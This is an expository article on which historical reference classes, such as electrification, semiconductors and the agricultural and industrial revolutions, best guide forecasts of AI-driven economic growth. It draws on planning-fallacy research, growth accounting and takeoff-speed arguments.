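# Choosing historical reference classes for AI-driven economic growth

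## What a reference class is, and what an AI growth forecast needs from one

Reference class forecasting is a way of predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to serve as a guide. Planners use the method to estimate what a railway will cost, and economists use it, often without naming it, when they ask how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth. Someone who starts from the spread of electricity will tend to expect growth of a few per cent a year, much as now, while someone who starts from the arrival of farming, or of human beings, may expect an economy that doubles in months or weeks. These two people may agree about what present AI systems can do and still disagree about which of these past changes AI most resembles.

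### Forecasting from similar cases

Suppose a student wants to know when she will finish an essay. She can plan to read on Tuesday, finish a draft by Thursday and make corrections at the weekend. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. Or she can check how long each of her last twenty assignments took, which is the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases.

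Most people take the inside view, which makes their predictions consistently too optimistic. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students to name a piece of schoolwork they meant to finish within the week. On average, the students expected to need 5.8 days and took 10.7. They rated their chance of finishing on time at 74%, but only 37% did. Students close to finishing an honours thesis predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. When another group thought aloud while predicting, about 74% of their remarks concerned the task ahead and 7% concerned past work.

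Buehler and his co-authors then tested whether thinking about past experience would improve predictions. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who simply made a prediction expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Recalling earlier assignments first made almost no difference (5.3 days predicted, 6.3 actual). A last group also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and describe a plausible way that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But in every group, individual predictions were still typically off by about two days. The last group's early and late errors cancelled out, but its members were no better at predicting which of them would finish early.

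That is good enough for a teacher scheduling a hundred essays, because the errors average out over many cases, but it is less reassuring for a forecaster predicting a single event such as AI-driven growth.

The outside view works for the student because she has many past assignments, and the new one differs from them about as much as they differ from each other. She wrote them all with the same habits and similar deadlines. The essay *Planning Fallacy*, which recommends the method, also requires the task to be broadly similar to a class of earlier projects. The record of those projects can be rough. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls asking a colleague on a writing project how similar teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

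Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes the first use in project management of a formal version of the outside view, for a tram line in Edinburgh. The forecaster collects past projects of the same type, records how far each one overran its budget, and uses those overruns to calculate how much to add to the new budget for a chosen chance of staying within it. The planners estimated that the tram would cost £320 million. The record of earlier projects suggested a budget of £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within it. The line opened three years late and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in the prices of the original estimate. The outside view moved the forecast in the right direction, but by much too little.

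### The reference class problem

It is often hard to decide which cases count as similar. To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash on its next flight, one could use the crash rate of all aircraft, of this make of aircraft, or of aircraft that this airline has flown in the past ten years. The flight belongs to all of these classes, but their crash rates differ, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. This is the reference class problem. Philosophers have often treated it as a defect of one theory of probability, which equates probabilities with frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the other main theories face versions of it as well, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief.

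The narrowest reference class contains the cases most like the new one, but it may contain too few to give a reliable estimate. For example, an airline may have had no crash in ten years, but its risk of a crash is still above zero.

Another reply is to find out which features matter. Someone valuing a house compares it with houses that have the same number of bathrooms and ignores the owners' eye colour, because many past sales show that price varies with bathrooms and not with eye colour. This works well when there are many cases, but few technologies have changed the whole economy, and each differs from the rest in dozens of ways. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the record alone which differences matter. They have to argue from how the technologies worked, which brings back much of the inside view. People disagree about how far to trust the exercise after that.

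### Light bulb, dynamo, microscope

The class that economists reach for most readily is the general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which appeared as a journal article in 1995, gave the term its standard meaning. Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. (Economists shorten the term to "GPT", which has nothing to do with the language models of that name.)

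The light bulb, an example from *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), shows why the last two criteria matter, because it meets neither. Better light let people see their work and avoid accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed bulbs. Once nearly every workplace had them, the direct gain was complete. Suppose the bulb made labour 5% more productive and took twenty years to spread. Growth would be about a quarter of a percentage point higher for those twenty years and then return to its old rate, while output stayed 5% above where it would otherwise have been. Economists call this an effect on the level of output rather than on its growth.

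The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical motion into current, did more than the light bulb. Factories had carried power from a central engine to their machines through belts. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy, which was a gain like the light bulb's. It also let firms rearrange their machines, and the new layouts brought further gains. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, with continual improvement in the core technology producing new ones. Growth stays higher for longer, though each gain still runs out.

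The microscope raises productivity by making research more productive, which makes it an invention in the method of invention. On Baily and colleagues' account, if each year of research yields more discoveries than before, productivity growth rises and stays higher. But one better instrument raises the pace of discovery only once. For the pace to keep rising, instruments have to keep improving, preferably through the research they speed up.

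The three kinds overlap. Baily and colleagues note this for the light bulb, since demand for electric light led to central power stations. They class printing as both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention, and they class generative AI, which produces text, images and code, the same way. Their list of general-purpose technologies runs from the domestication of plants through electricity to the internet. Accepting that AI belongs on this list narrows a growth forecast very little, because the list includes plant domestication, which came with a new way of life for the whole species, as well as technologies that left growth within its familiar range.

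### Measuring growth

Most forecasts give either a yearly growth rate or a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. For modest growth rates, the doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage rate. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the figure comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | the slow end of the forecasts |
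| 3% | 23 years | roughly the recent growth of world output |
| 19% | 4 years | the longer interval in Christiano's test, below |
| 30% | 2.6 years | the usual threshold for "explosive growth" |
| 100% | 1 year | the shorter interval in Christiano's test |

Output can grow because people work more, because firms build more equipment, or because the same work and equipment yield more. Total factor productivity captures the last of these. It is the part of output growth that extra labour and extra capital do not explain:

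growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output and capital both grow by 3% and labour by 1%, capital accounts for 1 point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points for total factor productivity. Because economists calculate this figure by subtraction, it also includes everything they failed to measure. Baily and colleagues quote Moses Abramovitz, who in 1956 called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance". The distinction between output and total factor productivity matters for AI because a boom in building data centres can raise output for several years without changing total factor productivity.

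Neither measure shows directly whether a change comes gradually or all at once. Writers on AI discuss this in terms of takeoff, the period in which AI moves growth or its own capability from the familiar pace to a much faster one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on output instead. A takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should precede a two-year one.) "Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year.

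Suppose annual growth is 3%, 5%, 8%, 13%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 70% and then 100%. Output more than doubles over years four to seven, before the year of 100% growth, so the test classes the takeoff as slow. If growth is instead 3%, 4%, 6%, 10% and then 100%, output rises by only a quarter in the four years before the jump, and the takeoff is fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. It identifies one clear case of output doubling without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. The figures for such early dates are sparse.

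Steady progress in AI can still fail the test. A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers the simplest case, in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when it goes from 2 to 4, as AI output rises from 1 to 3. Four years before that jump, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1, so the total nearly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling.

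By the same arithmetic, if AI output grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. By then AI has added just 12.5% to the total over the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI grew at a constant rate throughout. The person who replied expects people and AI to need each other for some work, which would slow the takeoff, but still raised the probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability lay in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. The classification therefore depends heavily on how one values AI's output, and a forecast of "fast" or "slow" is more useful if it includes the growth path.

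### Size, delay and acceleration

A past case may be a good guide to how large an effect will be but a poor guide to how long it will take, or the reverse. If two inventions each eventually make the economy 20% larger, one that spreads over five years adds nearly four percentage points to yearly growth during that period, while one that spreads over forty adds less than half a point, which people living through it may hardly notice. Either gain may also start late, while firms retrain staff and rebuild.

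Whether growth itself accelerates is a separate question. Once both inventions have spread, growth returns to its earlier rate. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% a year has a smaller effect at first than the 20% gain, but a larger one after about nineteen years, and the gap keeps widening. If each advance also speeds up the next, the growth rate keeps rising and no single figure describes it. A forecaster can reasonably take the delay from one case and the size from another if there is some reason to think that the causes of both are also present in AI.

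Forecasters have drawn on five main candidates for a reference class. Electricity spread to almost every factory and home, and firms reorganised their production around it. Semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips, made computing rapidly cheaper over several decades and went into most kinds of equipment. From the fifteenth century onwards, the printing press made texts, and the knowledge in them, cheap to copy. Farming and industry each brought the economy into a new growth mode, a long period of roughly constant growth. The economist Robin Hanson likened AI to these two revolutions in a 2008 debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. The last candidate is the evolution of humans, whose ancestors went from living much as other apes do to building things no other animal can, in a short time by evolutionary standards.

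## Electricity: large gains after a long delay

Economists who expect AI to change growth slowly often use electricity as a precedent. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In between, factory owners had to discover that electric power allowed a different kind of factory, and then build it.

### From one shaft to many motors

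In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned an iron or steel shaft, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) reconstructs this system and its replacement from engineers' reports of the time. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the main shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

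At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the layout of its machines had not changed.

In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. One department could work late without turning the shafts in the other departments, and the shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 a company in Connecticut built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive by belt from a central engine. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5–3% of production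 costs, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and move one without stopping the rest. The clear space overhead left room for travelling cranes, better lighting and skylights. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. The economic historian Paul David, whose paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made electrification the standard example of a delayed payoff, also pointed to the single-storey factory. Firms no longer had to stack production on several floors to keep it close to the engine.

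In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University told an engineers' meeting that, according to manufacturers' reports, electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so the figures probably overstate the gains. Still, driving machinery accounted for perhaps a twentieth of production costs, so no saving on power could have produced a comparable gain. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

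### How long the delay was

The first two columns of figures below come from different parts of Devine's evidence and together show how far productivity lagged behind the adoption of electric motors.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
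| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, while the motors' share doubled, and output per hour rose by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, began to recover. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital, these indexes imply that total factor productivity grew by about 0.1% a year in the first decade and 5% a year in the second. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that David found an acceleration of the same size. Some of the acceleration occurred because factories began to buy electricity, so the workers and equipment that had generated it on site no longer counted among manufacturing's inputs.

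Devine's account suggests several reasons for the delay. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Electricity from utilities became cheap only after they had built large stations with steam turbines. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories still ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, but in 1919, 57% ran on electricity they bought. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so utilities found it easier to sell the new system to firms putting up new buildings. Engineers also took time to agree on what to build, and one at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

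The length of the delay depends on the starting date. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, light bulbs were available by 1879 and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, which gives a delay of about forty years. In her February 2026 speech *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts from Michael Faraday's generation of an electric current around 1830 and puts the delay at nearly a hundred years. She dates AI from the research of the 1940s and 1950s, so a hundred-year delay would end in the 2040s or 2050s. A forty-year delay counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would end in the 2060s.

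The same problem affects comparisons between technologies. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports Crafts's finding that steam raised productivity only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. James Watt had patented his improved engine about sixty years earlier. Information technology brought larger gains than early steam had, and they came sooner, in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first commercial microprocessor.

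Kishtainy thinks AI's effects may come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies if computing is the guide. The delays of sixty, forty and 25 years do get shorter, but three cases are very few, and the length of the last delay depends on the starting point. Counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, it is about 45 years, no shorter than electricity's. David would not have treated forty years as a constant, since he stressed in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, that such transitions depend on circumstance and on the path already taken.

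### Why productivity may fall before it rises

While a firm reorganises, its measured productivity can fall even if the reorganisation is a good investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) summarises the J-curve as a temporary dip in efficiency when firms adopt AI, followed by gains once they have adjusted, built up new skills and restructured.

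Part of the dip is an accounting effect. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign how the work is done. Statisticians would record a new machine as an investment, but they mostly do not record a new layout or a retrained workforce. Measured output therefore falls to 90 and productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have made something of value. The next year all 100 go back to production, and the new design lets them make 104 units. Measured productivity jumps by almost 16%, but the firm makes only 4% more than it did at the start. Even the 4% overstates technical progress, because some of it is the return on ten worker-years of labour that nobody recorded as an investment.

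This makes weak productivity figures difficult to interpret, since a technology that will raise productivity in ten years can look just like one that never will. Economist Brad DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* describes a further complication, using the example of an online retailer that adds a language model and the servers to run it, then sells the same products as before. Shoppers may much prefer asking for things in ordinary language, but the accounts show only that the retailer needs more resources for each sale. Unlike the drop caused by a redesign, this drop in measured productivity may not reverse later.

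Evidence from individual firms can help show whether the J-curve explains weak productivity figures. Daly recalls that in the mid-1990s Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official figures, which showed little benefit from computers. He looked at industry data and listened to executives. Staff at the San Francisco Fed visited factories and found businesses asking how to change the way they produced things, as firms had once done with electricity. Later revisions to the data showed that productivity growth had begun to pick up before 1995. Without evidence from firms, the J-curve could easily be misused to excuse any disappointing number. If few firms are reorganising, there is little hidden investment to produce gains later.

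### The case that AI belongs with electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They argue that inventing AI methods, building useful applications, and adopting them each happen at their own pace, and that adoption can trail what the technology can do by decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous. In slides of the same name for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform the economy with "Over decades."

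In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They expect gradual effects even if AI improves rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology and a better model does not remove them. People have to learn how to use a tool, and then organisations and sometimes laws have to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are enormous and increasingly obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation holds up the rest. In a field such as law, both sides may use AI to do more work against each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

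Daly's example from banking shows what the early stage of this might look like. Several lenders use AI to review documents at the start of a loan application and to check the application at the end. That saves time and money, but the steps in between haven't changed. She compares this to replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the same floor layout. DeLong makes the same comparison and expects AI's benefits to be real, delayed and uneven. Daly is less certain. She thinks it may be too early to see the gains, or that present AI may not be the invention that makes firms reorganise.

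Few near-term events could prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, which is a weakness of their position. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and the one development they say would make this more likely is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Even then, they expect the outside obstacles to remain.

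### How AI differs from an electric motor

**The networks already exist.** Factories had to wait for power stations, transmission lines and suitable motors, whereas people can use AI through the phones, computers and internet connections they already have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the argument that AI adoption is already far faster than electricity's was, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not the same as diffusion. Curious people can try a product within two months, but a company needs longer to change how it works.

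Electrification gives some idea of how much time the existing networks could save. Electric motors took almost forty years from the first power stations to supply half the power for factory machinery, and most of the productivity surge came in the decade after that. AI probably can't skip all of the first period, because engineers were also learning during it. They were arguing about individual motors by 1895, and the factories that finally used them well drew on 25 years of trial and error. If AI could skip the whole period, the remaining delay might be closer to ten years than forty, so the saving could be anything from a few years to about three decades.

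**AI can help with the redesign**, whereas a motor could not help plan a better factory layout. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide engineering and installation free, because a motor alone did not guarantee higher output. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere for much the same reason. If AI systems could do this work themselves, expert help would no longer be scarce. People who expect rapid diffusion think that highly capable systems would learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems, so past delays would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

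Trying out a new arrangement is also much cheaper when the work is digital. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, an OpenAI tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Users can save the instructions for a complex task as a "skill" and share it with others. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between 1 March and 11 June 2026, a faster change than anyone could have made by rebuilding factories.

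But the same study contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Almost all of OpenAI's staff use Codex every week, while only 17.3% of its business customers' users had used it in the previous four weeks. Johnston and colleagues argue that use would be similar wherever the same model was available if the quality of the technology were all that mattered. The gap shows that having access is not enough, but it doesn't show how long an ordinary company would take to catch up, because OpenAI's staff know the tools unusually well and can use them without limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI may not raise productivity, goes further, arguing that better AI moves the organisational difficulties around without removing them, since someone still has to decide which tasks to give it and how to fit the results together.

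The most serious problem with comparing AI to electricity seems to be that AI may replace the worker. The first motors brought small gains because they replaced only a factory's power source, which was a small part of its costs. Even free power would have saved only about 5%, and the rest of the gains had to come from reorganisation. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income across the economy. If AI could do a third of all paid work at negligible cost within existing jobs and procedures, total costs would fall by about 22%. The comparison between a bank that uses AI without changing its loan process and a factory that put a motor on its old shaft therefore holds only while AI does a small part of the work.

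The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a related objection. When machines replaced human muscle, people moved to work that needed their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over that work too. A gradual start would not settle whether AI is the same kind of technology as earlier ones because, as the blogger oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, different kinds of technology can all affect the economy gradually.

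The good replies to this concern how soon AI could replace workers more than whether it would matter. Much work is physical, such as Kishtainy's examples of cutting hair and soothing a crying toddler. Even in office work, the tasks AI cannot do may limit what a firm gains from the tasks it can. Doctors work under malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation, so a hospital could not simply hand over diagnosis once a model became more accurate than its staff. Some of these rules exist because mistakes can kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI should stay in place. But such rules are much less strict in some industries, and there new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did with electricity, without waiting for older firms to change.

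### A steady 2% a year

Electrification transformed manufacturing but barely changed the long-run growth rate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth per person has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the first power stations, the long delay that followed and the surge of the 1920s. Devine's figures for total national output, which also reflect population growth, show growth of about 3.3% a year from 1890 to 1920 and 2.9% from 1920 to 1930, by which time the Depression had begun.

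The surge in factories is hard to see in these totals partly because manufacturing was only one part of the economy. If a sector produces a quarter of all output and its growth rate rises by five percentage points, national growth rises by only about 1.25 points, and that increase ends when firms have finished rearranging their factories. Other sectors may be slowing down at the same time.

Electricity may have been important even though the growth trend stayed steady. At 2% a year, income per person rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. Without electricity and other inventions, growth might well have slowed as the gains from steam and railways ran out. Nobody can observe an American economy without electricity, so nobody can tell from the growth record alone how much of the 2% came from it. If AI plays the same part, it will take over from computers as a source of growth, and the best forecast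 is that income per person will continue to grow at about 2% a year. A forecaster who expects AI to be as important as electricity should therefore not expect growth to accelerate much, except perhaps for a decade or so once firms have reorganised.

Even the example of electricity may overstate how closely growth has been tied to great inventions. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) considers electrification a good comparison but wants to give two other episodes equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s faded disappointingly early.

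Crafts also argues that the industrial revolution mattered more as an invention in the method of invention than for the productivity growth it brought at the time, and that AI may be another such invention. If so, electricity could still be a good guide to the first few decades of AI-driven growth but lead to forecasts that are much too low for the longer run.

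## Semiconductors: very fast improvement and modest effects on total output

AI is improving much faster than electric motors did, which is one reason to doubt that electricity is a good guide to its effects. Computer chips also improved very fast for decades, so they show what fast improvement can do to an economy. But people draw opposite conclusions from them. Economists who look at total output note that it grew about 2% a year throughout the computer age, and they expect AI to change that rate only slowly. Others look at the chip industry itself, where research produced extraordinary gains, and ask what would happen if chips could do the research.

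### Half a century of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that each new memory chip held about twice as many transistors (the switches that store and process information) as the one before. Moore's law, as usually stated today, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the price of memory chips of a given performance fell by a factor of 27,270 between 1974 and 1996. In the National Academies' *Economic Growth and Semiconductor Productivity*, Randall Isaac of IBM says semiconductor performance has improved by nine orders of magnitude, or a billionfold, since 1960.

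Information technology (IT) raises output per hour in two ways. The firms that make chips and computers produce more from the same inputs, and everyone else works with more and better machines. The table adds the two effects, using the growth accounts in the Issues in Science and Technology article.

| US growth in output per hour, % a year | 1948–73 | 1973–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
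| Total | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| From information technology | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| From everything else | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour grew fastest before 1973, when computers contributed almost nothing to its growth. By the late 1990s IT accounted for most of the growth, but the overall rate was still lower than it had been before 1973.

The late 1990s show what happened when a fast-moving technology sped up further. Around 1995, under stiffer competition, chipmakers began releasing new generations every two years instead of every three. The annual fall in computer prices doubled from 16% to 32%, and businesses bought far more computers. IT's contribution to productivity growth also doubled, but that added only 0.7 percentage points a year. The services that computers provided were growing by 36% a year but made up just 1.6% of national income in 1999, so they contributed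 about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth (36% × 1.6%).

The surge lasted until about 2004. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites the economist Robert Gordon's view that it was temporary and that productivity would then grow no faster than it had between 1973 and 1996. The paper's own figures imply that total factor productivity grew no faster from 2000 to 2014 than in the 1980s, even though the later period includes the last years of the surge.

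Computing's share of the economy has also shrunk. The share of income that goes to the owners of computers and other IT rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, according to Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk. (An earlier series he showed at the San Francisco Fed in 2025 has lower levels but the same rise and fall.) Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown. A given percentage increase in computing therefore adds about 30% less to growth than it did at the peak.

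Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. They might well have expected most workers to become obsolete, and few people would have guessed that income per person would keep growing at 2% a year.

### Why free software would add about 2%

The usual explanation is that production requires many different tasks, and the ones that improve slowest, the weak links, limit total output. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, and better engines or computers could not have prevented it. Many jobs work in a similar way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to radiologists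 doing more than reading scans.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much an economy with weak links would gain if software became free and unlimited. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with all quantities set to 1 at the start, the relationship between output and its inputs is

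1 / output = 0.98 / (everything else) + 0.02 / software

This works like adding up the time taken by each stage of a journey. Software is 2% of the economy, so it corresponds to a stage that takes 2% of the total time. If software becomes unlimited, that stage takes no time, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%.

For other elasticities, the general formula is

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

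where s is the share of the economy that becomes free and σ is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti also apply it to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume this earns half of all labour income, or about a third of total income. The last row below applies the same formula to 95% of the economy.

| Share of the economy that becomes free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
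|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In most of their work, Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They cite studies of how easily machines replace workers in general, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those studies also count cases where a firm gives a whole task to a machine. At 0.3, free cognitive work would raise output by 19%. Spread over twenty years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and then the effect ends. But estimates in the literature vary widely, and at the upper end of the range the gain would be well over 100%.

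The formula also assumes that everyone who did the newly free work then does nothing, when they could do other work. Suppose AI took over all cognitive work, and the people who used to do it all moved with their equipment to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them. Those tasks would then have 50% more inputs, and total output would rise by about 78% instead of 19%. The real figure would probably lie between the two, since not all accountants could become electricians, and those who could would need time to train.

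This matters for the main claim of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that AI may well speed up growth eventually, but only after it has automated the "vast majority" of weak links. The formula supports this if nobody changes jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3, output then doubles only when 80% of the economy has become free, and rises tenfold only at 99.5%. If all the displaced workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, 38% is enough for a doubling and 80% for a tenfold rise. The weak-links argument still holds in that case, but the large gains could come much earlier.

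### How research became better chips

We can judge how hard it was to improve chips by comparing the improvement with the research that went into it, but not from the economy's 2% growth rate. Bloom and colleagues made this comparison in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They divided the research spending of the main semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers by the wage of a highly educated worker to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

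Chip density grew at a steady rate throughout, so each researcher's contribution to that growth rate fell by the same factor. The decline averaged 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity halved about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose research one counts. In the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues, it ranges from eightfold under the narrowest count of the industry's semiconductor research to 26-fold under the broadest.

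Chip research continued to produce large gains despite this result. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counters that chips had become about 32 million times denser by the time each doubling needed so many more researchers. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as many transistors as the first, for perhaps 25 times the effort. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Both descriptions are correct, but a forecaster needs to know how quickly the research gets harder compared with how quickly the technology improves.

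Bloom and colleagues estimate this too. They assume that

growth rate of the technology = constant × researchers / (level of the technology)^β

A higher β means that progress gets harder more quickly as the technology advances. If growth is steady, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. (Doubling every two years is 35% annual growth with continuous compounding, or 41% with annual compounding.) For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s while productivity growth fell by just under half, and the working paper's estimate of β is 3.4.

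The reciprocal of each of these figures is the returns to research, the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Returns are about 5 for chips, by far the highest of any case in the study, and about 0.3 for the economy as a whole. Research productivity in the chip industry fell quickly only because firms expanded their research so fast, which they did because so many other industries wanted better chips.

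### Designers who run on their own chips

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a very different lesson from this history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that Moore's law describes how fast human engineers solved a series of problems, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. He recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace even after an ordinary computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

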